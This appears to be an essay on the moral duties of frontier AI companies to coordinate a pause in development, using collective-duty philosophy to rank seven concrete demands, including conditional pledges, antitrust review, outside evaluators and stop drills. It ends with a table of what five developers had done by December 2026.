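In *Group duties*, Stephanie Collins (2019) argues that only collectives can have duties of their own. A collective is a group that can make decisions as a group, as a company or a state can. A coalition shares a goal but has no procedure for deciding together, and a combination has neither. OpenAI is a collective, but the five developers together are at most a coalition, so on her view "the industry" cannot have a duty to pause.

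The companies still have duties. Collins argues in *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties* that when only an organised group could do what is needed and no such group exists, individuals have duties to take steps towards forming one. Once it exists, the group has the duty to act. In AI, the group could consist of the five companies and an arbitrator whose decisions bind them all. Today, each company would have a duty to help set this up by drafting terms, asking for legal permission and paying for ways for the companies to inspect one another, but it would have no duty to pause alone.

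In *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), Anne Schwenkenbecher argues that several people can hold a duty jointly without first being organised, if they can do together what none of them can do alone and each has good reason to ask what "we" should do. Suppose two strangers find a man pinned under a motorcycle that takes two people to lift. They ought to lift the motorcycle, and each ought to take hold of it and look to the other to do the same. It would be odd to say that their only duty is to form a group to lift it.

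Joint duties are harder to defend for large, scattered groups, whose members may not know what the others can do or think. But five companies whose leaders answer one another's essays within hours are more like the two strangers. Schwenkenbecher's view therefore supports a stronger demand on them than Collins's does. If the companies could pause together and each knows it, they jointly ought to pause, and each does its part by signing a conditional pledge.

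Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) explains what a company should do when only some of its rivals will help. In his main example, Whiff and Poof each have a button, and the numbers show how much good results for everyone:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each has done the best he could, given what the other did. Neither has done wrong under a theory that requires each person only to do whatever has the best results, although the result would have been better by 4 if both had pushed. Regan's rule is that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results possible, given how the non-cooperators behave. To follow this rule, a person has to find out who the other cooperators are, predict what the rest will do, work out the best plan for the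 cooperators and do their part in it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if all five developers race and 15% if all five pause. If Meta and SpaceXAI would race regardless, a long pause by the other three might raise the chance to 23% because less careful companies would take the lead. If the three instead waited two months between models and shared warnings about dangerous behaviour, the chance might be 18%. The three should then choose the two-month wait, but all five should pause if Meta and SpaceXAI would cooperate too.

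Regan's rule largely answers the objection that demands on developers burden the scrupulous ones. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The rule doesn't require a careful company to act as if its rivals were careful too. But it does require the company to find out which rivals would cooperate, so Anthropic can't just assume the answer.

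### Seven demands

The table ranks seven demands, roughly, by what each costs a company while no rival has responded.

| Demand | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish exact terms for a pause | A two-page draft with names and dates | Staff time and some bargaining power |
| Seek legal clearance | A request to the Justice Department for a business review letter | Legal fees and months of waiting |
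| Sign a conditional pledge | A signed copy held by a trustee until the other four sign | A difficult board meeting and nervous investors |
| Stop lobbying against the devices it says it wants | Publishing every draft bill it gives to Congress | Some favourable laws |
| Pay for verification research | $50 million a year | The money |
| Accept outside checks before any agreement | Assessors who read the safety plan before a large training run starts | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets |
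| Keep the ability to stop and restart safely | A two-day drill every three months | About 2% of the year's training time |

#### Terms, clearance and a signature

Complete terms would specify who pauses, what triggers the pause, how compliance is checked, what the penalties are and when the pause ends. Anthropic could publish something like this: "We will start no training run above 10^26 operations for 90 days from 1 March 2027 if OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI promise the same by 1 February. METR will check all five of us. A company that breaks its promise forfeits a $1 billion deposit." These may be bad terms, but rivals could propose changes to specific sentences, which they can't do when a company says only that it expects to pause.

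One objection is that a negotiator who reveals the least he would accept will usually get no more than that. If Anthropic were willing to pause without SpaceXAI and said so publicly, SpaceXAI could safely stay out. Anthropic can avoid this by publishing the version that requires all five developers and privately giving its fallback to an intermediary. Companies also already give up information when they think it matters enough, as OpenAI did by publishing its perplexity scores.

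Developers should send the draft to the Justice Department first, for antitrust review. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) criticizes Amodei's plan for always making a real slowdown depend on others, but a company can ask for legal permission on its own. A company that blames antitrust law for its failure to coordinate should be able to show that it asked. Even if the department refused, Congress could learn from the refusal what to change.

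A company should not be asked to deliver a treaty, because only states can make one, but it can draft the text and publicly ask its government to act on it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concludes that the slowdown probably won't happen, noting that Trump rejected it and that China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Altman thinks OpenAI needs official support mainly for international coordination and that companies should first do what they can on their own, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

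Signing brings a different risk, because an early commitment may lock in a bad design. Anthropic's safety policy once had such a flaw. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports the company's argument that its old thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A contract with the same kind of threshold would have given five companies that incentive.

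Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends treating early commitments like the first version of a software product, to be released, tested and improved. He wants critics to worry less about lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they settle the open questions. This approach is sensible for safeguards but risky for a promise to pause, because Anthropic's 2026 revision, whose drafting Karnofsky led, removed that promise. A mutual pledge could allow changes only if four of the five signers agreed, so that no company could release itself by revising the terms alone. It could also limit the first pause to 30 days and expire after a year, so that a bad design would delay each company by only a month.

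The revised policy does contain one promise that resembles an open pledge. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy this. If they all did, one company's improvement could spread to the rest, but every company could also keep the promise by waiting for another to go first. A pledge that takes effect for everyone at once doesn't have this weakness.

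#### Lobbying and research money

A company that asks for limits in public and resists them in private makes its offer to pause less believable. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, with wording apparently meant to keep states from blocking dangerous AI. A month later, Amodei wrote in an essay that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas. Anthropic could resolve the conflict by publishing a new draft that matches the essay. OpenAI has a similar problem because its president, Greg Brockman, now calls for limits on superintelligence but helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against a sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

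Amodei replied to one critic of the bill, Nathan Calvin, by listing choices that he thinks show good faith, including support for California's safety law and for export controls. Mowshowitz agrees that those choices required substantial sacrifices. A company may oppose a badly written limit while wanting a good one. The demand should therefore be that any company opposing such a bill publish the amendment that would win its support.

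Money for verification research is easier to judge because anyone can count it. A tenth of 1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November would be $81 million, about eight times the annual budget of the American government's AI testing institute. That could pay for trial inspections or searches for hidden clusters. Every company benefits from better inspection methods no matter who funds them, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The companies could first use an assurance contract for this funding. Each of the five could promise $50 million on condition that the other four do the same, which would raise $250 million and show whether they can complete a conditional agreement when the stakes are low.

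If only the careful companies paid, they would also be paying for their rivals. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei's view that regulation works best because it covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily, but argues that such rules would create a cartel and strangle new companies. A levy proportional to spending on training would avoid most of that harm, since a start-up would pay almost nothing.

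#### Checks and a practised stop

Outside checks are useful before an agreement because inspectors need time to learn how a company works. Altman says OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that a run will be safe, before any reinforcement-learning run it expects to make a model much more capable. OpenAI could let its assessors read each safety case before the run starts and later publish whether the company kept to it.

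Companies resist disclosure because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open. Rivals also have to trust evaluators they didn't choose. The American Conservative notes that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. OpenAI might prefer another evaluator for that reason, even though these ties don't show that METR is biased. Each company could let a rival pick one of its evaluators from an agreed list.

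A developer's ability to stop is partly technical. Developers save copies of a model during training, so halting a run loses only the work since the last copy. Finding every smaller experiment and unattended agent is harder, as is checking security before restarting them. Practicing these steps in a two-day drill every three months would take eight days a year. The drills would also help an agreement last, because a company that can restart quickly can respond to cheating by others.

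But a company that can restart within hours can cheat just as quickly. The drill should therefore include the evaluators, who would practise confirming that everything had stopped and detecting any restart.

### Leaders, followers and researchers

A leading company should publish its terms first. If Amodei is right that the company in front has the most influence on its rivals, terms from Anthropic would influence the other four companies more than terms from a company in fifth place, and critics can fairly ask him to use that influence. A leader can also better afford the expensive demands. An evaluation team costing $20 million a year takes 0.1% of annual revenue at a $20 billion company, but 10% at a company with revenue of $200 million.

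A follower gives up less than the leader by signing, because it may gain ground while the leader waits. Its main duty is to promise not to use the pause to catch up. Suppose it is six months behind and the leader offers to stop for nine months. If the terms let the follower work for six months, it will catch up, so the leader will probably refuse them. If the follower stops at once, it stays six months behind. They could halve the gap by letting the follower work for three months and then stop for six. A follower can reasonably refuse terms that would keep it behind forever, but it should say what gap it would accept.

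An individual researcher can't publish a company's terms for pausing or admit inspectors. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins argues that when a group has duties, its members acquire duties of their own, such as helping the group fulfil its duties. Her example is the citizens of a wealthy state. If the same is true of employees, researchers should ask managers why the company hasn't published terms, and say whether they themselves would support a pause. At Anthropic, many staff can read the unredacted risk reports and anonymously report possible breaches of the safety policy, so they have a stronger duty to speak up than outsiders do.

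Asking a researcher to sign a statement like the July letter is a small request. Asking them to join a walkout is a much larger one, and would require a strike fund first. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, but nobody can demand that other researchers do the same. If only the worried researchers left, the company would lose the people most likely to object.

### What the companies had done by December 2026

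In the table, "unknown" means that there is no confirmation either way, so it doesn't count against a company.

| Demand | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish exact terms | Two general conditions | A measure without a limit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Seek legal clearance | Called for a waiver | Saw no need for one to begin safety work | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
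| Sign a conditional pledge | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Stop contrary lobbying | Mixed record | Mixed record | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pay for verification research | Promised to help, amount unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Accept outside checks | METR and others inside | Agreements with four assessors | Signed the White House Accord | Signed the White House Accord | Signed the White House Accord |
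| Be able to stop and restart | Stopped and resumed some training | Stopped and restarted after 11 days | Unknown | Delayed a model, ability to stop training unknown | Unknown |

The White House Accord of September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so signing it is a weaker step than giving evaluators access.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published complete terms for a mutual pause. Anthropic's June text was too general to sign, and when Amodei called for limits on the rate of progress in September, he did not propose a specific rate. Anthropic has written in more detail about regulation. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June sets out obligations that governments should impose on developers, including tests for catastrophic risks and disclosure of incidents.

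In their November post, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. A rival could agree with that today without changing anything it does. OpenAI has had time to be more specific, since its leaders were already proposing international inspections and possible restrictions on dangerous systems in 2023, according to Business Standard.

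Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have no known complete terms, but this is weaker evidence because less is known about what they have published. Their safety policies from 2025 deal mainly with their own models. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether others did, which is closer to a competitor clause than to an offer. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, wrote that it might temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe more likely. Any of the three may have gone further since.

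Their leaders' statements in 2026 don't fill the gap. Hassabis supported Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk backed it by saying "Dario is right", without outlining a policy. Meta differs because Zuckerberg doesn't claim to want an industry-wide slowdown. Critics can still ask Meta to accept inspections and practise stopping, since those would make its own models safer. But before they demand terms for a pause, they have to persuade Meta that one might be needed.
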